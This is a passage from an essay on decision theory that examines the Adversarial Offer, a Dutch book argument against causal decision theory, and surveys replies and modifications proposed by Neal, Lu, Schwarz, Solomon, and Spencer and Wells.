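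A CDT buyer pays the $0.20. He knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which one. He treats Tuesday's choice as an event to forecast and values it as an outsider would. He expects to lose $0.25, so paying $0.20 is cheaper, but he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

This set of deals is what philosophers call a Dutch book, because the agent accepts each one and together they lose him money whatever happens. The trouble comes from what he will do on Tuesday, so someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. The seller would prefer him to refuse to pay, because she expects to make $0.25 from the sale.

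Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five replies. A defender of CDT could say that the sale is impossible to set up, that it is irrelevant, or that the loss is acceptable. She could also modify CDT or give up its core.

### Could the buyer be unpredictable?

Since the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, a CDT buyer is safe only if he is completely unpredictable, and most people aren't. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a computer program that plays rock-paper-scissors online. By October 2020, after some 2.2 million rounds, its reported wins outnumbered its losses by 61%.

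A defender could say that a predictable person isn't really following CDT. This would mean that a deterministic computer program could never follow CDT if the seller had its source code, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. It would also mean that the trading agent in the virus case couldn't be a CDT agent.

If the buyer instead tosses a coin that the seller can't predict to choose between the boxes, he has at least an even chance of getting $3 and makes an average profit of at least $0.50. However, CDT never strictly prefers the coin to the better box. At most it is indifferent, and then it equally permits him to break the tie alphabetically.

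The seller can also punish randomising by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin to choose one. A buyer who randomises then loses about $1, so a CDT buyer buys a box without randomising.

Neal replies that CDT itself can make an agent choose at random. He discusses a related problem of Ahmed's called Newcomb insurance, in which the agent plays a version of Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the predictor was right. On one way of applying CDT, each choice looks worse as the agent becomes more inclined to make it. Neal imagines a display showing the agent's current choice and a button that changes it. A bell rings when about ten minutes remain, but she can't tell exactly when time will run out, and whatever the display shows then is final. She keeps pressing the button because the other choice keeps looking better, so her final choice is effectively random, although she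 never decided to randomise. Neal concludes that banning randomising amounts to banning CDT, and that predicting her choice would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts.

Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. It may well do so for people, since a buyer who leans towards box 1 will start to prefer box 2. But Newcomb insurance needs a predictor who is right more than 75% of the time, whereas this seller can profit from a much smaller edge. The argument also doesn't protect a deterministic program, because a copy with the same inputs would press the button at the same moments.

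### Paying for a coin that Death can't predict

In his case *Dicing with Death*, Ahmed asks whether it is worth paying to randomise, using the Damascus story with the coin that Death can't predict. Suppose survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the coin costs a small fee *d*, so that using it is worth 5 − *d*. As before, CDT never recommends the coin, because at least one city always looks worth 5 or more. The same reasoning made at least one of the seller's boxes look like a bargain.

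Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT here. As the agent leans towards one city, she should expect Death to be there, which makes the other more attractive. She ends up evenly undecided, and whatever breaks the tie will seem random to her. If she can randomise for free this way, she has no reason to pay for a coin.

Lu also doubts that Death could predict how the tie would break. Statistics about her past wouldn't cover such an unusual event, and a simulation of her reasoning would get only as far as the tie. The second point seems hasty, because something in her brain has to break the tie, and a sufficiently detailed simulation would include it.

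Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, works out the average results for each combination of things Death might be able to predict:

| Death can predict | CDT agent who stays undecided | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only if Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided in that case, because an undecided agent is sure to die and every definite choice looks better to her. But no definite choice is stable either. If she is sure she will use the coin, she would rather go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. Schwarz suggests that decision theory might give no recommendation here, or might need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options.

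Lu thinks people favour the coin because they imagine it interferes with the prediction. Suppose a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles to see where the ball will go. A gadget that randomises her kick but leaves a small scar would be worth using. Lu thinks she shouldn't use it if the goalkeeper guesses where she'll kick when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. But if he still saves 99% of ordinary kicks and can't predict the gadget, she can expect to score about half the time with it and almost never without it. Someone who doesn't already accept CDT may well think she should use it.

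Lu admits that CDT agents will do badly if Death really can predict them and they can't randomise for free, but blames the situation, saying that a rational agent can only make the best of the options she has. That defence is reasonable for someone facing Death, but less so for the seller's customer, who could keep his dollar.

### Is the loss irrelevant or acceptable?

Some defenders might say that CDT isn't meant for such cases, so they aren't a fair test of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the sale closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages. They add that even if predictable agents were outside CDT's scope, we would still want a theory that gave good advice to such agents, including AI systems that run on known code.

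Others might accept the loss and question whether a Dutch book shows that someone is irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected value are themselves Dutch books, so it would be odd to accept those arguments and ignore this one.

A more specific defence is that an agent can reasonably judge a choice differently at different times. For example, CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem changes after the prediction because the agent can no longer influence what is in the box. But in the two-day sale, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence what is in the boxes on either Monday or Tuesday. The buyer's valuation changes between those days only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

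This seems a good answer to the defence, but it doesn't show that EDT is better overall. EDT agents also lose money voluntarily, to the termite predictor and in Wells's example with the light. Weatherson says that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other.

### Modifying CDT

One proposal requires a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that CDT still rates it best once the agent knows they will make it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In the Adversarial Offer, no choice is ratifiable. A buyer who knows they will buy box 1 would rather buy box 2, and one who knows they will buy box 2 would rather buy box 1. A buyer who knows they will decline expects both boxes to be full, so they would rather buy one.

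If the buyer can randomise unpredictably, choosing each box with a 50% chance is ratifiable and profitable. But the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts he will randomise. A buyer who knew he was about to randomise would then rather buy nothing, so again no option is ratifiable.

Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* is probably the strongest published reply. Schwarz says that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the boxes using the buyer's beliefs from before he deliberates. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, a choice has to look best at the time the agent makes it. The buyer then can't rationally settle on either box or on declining, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT buyer, and has no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday.

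If the seller *can* foresee it, the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz thinks declining still seems better than buying, but he could understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. Paying on Monday would then make sense for a buyer who expected to do something stupid on Tuesday.

This largely answers the charge that CDT *recommends* a sure loss. But it may leave the buyer without advice when the seller is good at predicting him, which is when he most needs it. In the post about Death, Schwarz suggests ranking unstable options by how well the agent expects to do once she is sure of choosing them. By that measure, the buyer should decline, because he expects to lose $0.25 by buying and nothing by declining. Those are EDT's figures, though, so a causal decision theorist would be using EDT's standard whenever CDT gave no answer.

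Schwarz finds another case, devised by Gallow, more puzzling. Three boxes stand in a circle. The predictor puts nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a $100 debt in the one before. After taking a box, the agent can pay $60 to swap it for the next. Under CDT, she should swap whichever box she took, because the next box is always worth $100 more than hers. With a perfect predictor, she ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even.

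Swapping *is* stable, so CDT must give a verdict on it. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts the debt in the first box if the agent will swap and otherwise leaves it empty. He therefore falls back on the defence from unequal opportunities, although he concedes that, strictly speaking, CDT agents don't start with worse options.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, suggests making CDT averse to risk. Solomon discusses a similar problem from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*, in which an agent can take either one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expects the agent not to take, or $50 in each box if she expects the agent to take the envelope. Under ordinary CDT, at least one box always looks worth $50 or more, so the agent never takes the envelope. Solomon shows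 that the agent may take it if they give less weight to the probability of a better outcome, for example by squaring that probability.

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer adds an earlier choice, much like the Monday offer. The agent can take $35 or enter a room where she will face the envelope and the boxes. A CDT agent expects to choose a box and do badly, so she takes the $35, even though she could get $40 for certain in the room. Solomon's risk-averse agent can avoid this if she expects to take the envelope.

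Solomon doesn't discuss the Adversarial Offer, which stipulates that the buyer is risk-neutral. A buyer who weighted prizes by the square of their probability would value an even chance of $3 at only $0.75, so he could decline. But a seller who predicted correctly 90% of the time could raise the prize to $5. The buyer would value an even chance of $5 at $1.25, so he would buy, and the seller would expect to give away only $0.50.

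Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss two other changes. One is to follow whatever policy CDT would have chosen before the first decision. This prevents the sure loss on Monday, because a policy of refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel. It doesn't help in the original sale, where there is only one decision. It can also make irrelevant choices matter. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one reading of the proposal, she should take one box because the peppermint decision came before the scan.

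The other change is to let the buyer use several sets of probabilities. In one set, box 1 is probably empty, and in another, box 2 is. If he judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, he declines both boxes. He still takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gives him $1,000 more under every set. This change seems to handle the sale better than the others, but the buyer may also turn down good bets because he is unsure of the odds.

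### Giving up the core of CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. They think CDT needs substantial changes, perhaps including abandoning the usual form of the causal dominance principle, which says that an agent should prefer one act to another if it turns out better in every situation she can't affect. This principle is the standard argument for taking both boxes. Anyone who rejects both the principle and two-boxing can turn to EDT or another theory that recommends taking one box.

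Spencer and Wells reject the principle but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. As Neal explains, they want an agent to be guided only by a quantity that she can keep track of as she chooses. There must be an option that she knows is best by that measure, and she must still know this on the assumption that she takes it. CDT's expected value fails this test in the sale, because a buyer who settles on one box will then prefer the other. It passes in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who settles on both boxes still knows that they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

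Paying the blackmailer also passes this test, because a victim who decides to pay still knows that paying costs her $999,000 less than refusing. Changes to CDT that rely on its choices being unstable may therefore save the buyer his dollar, but they give a victim who already has the letter no reason to refuse.
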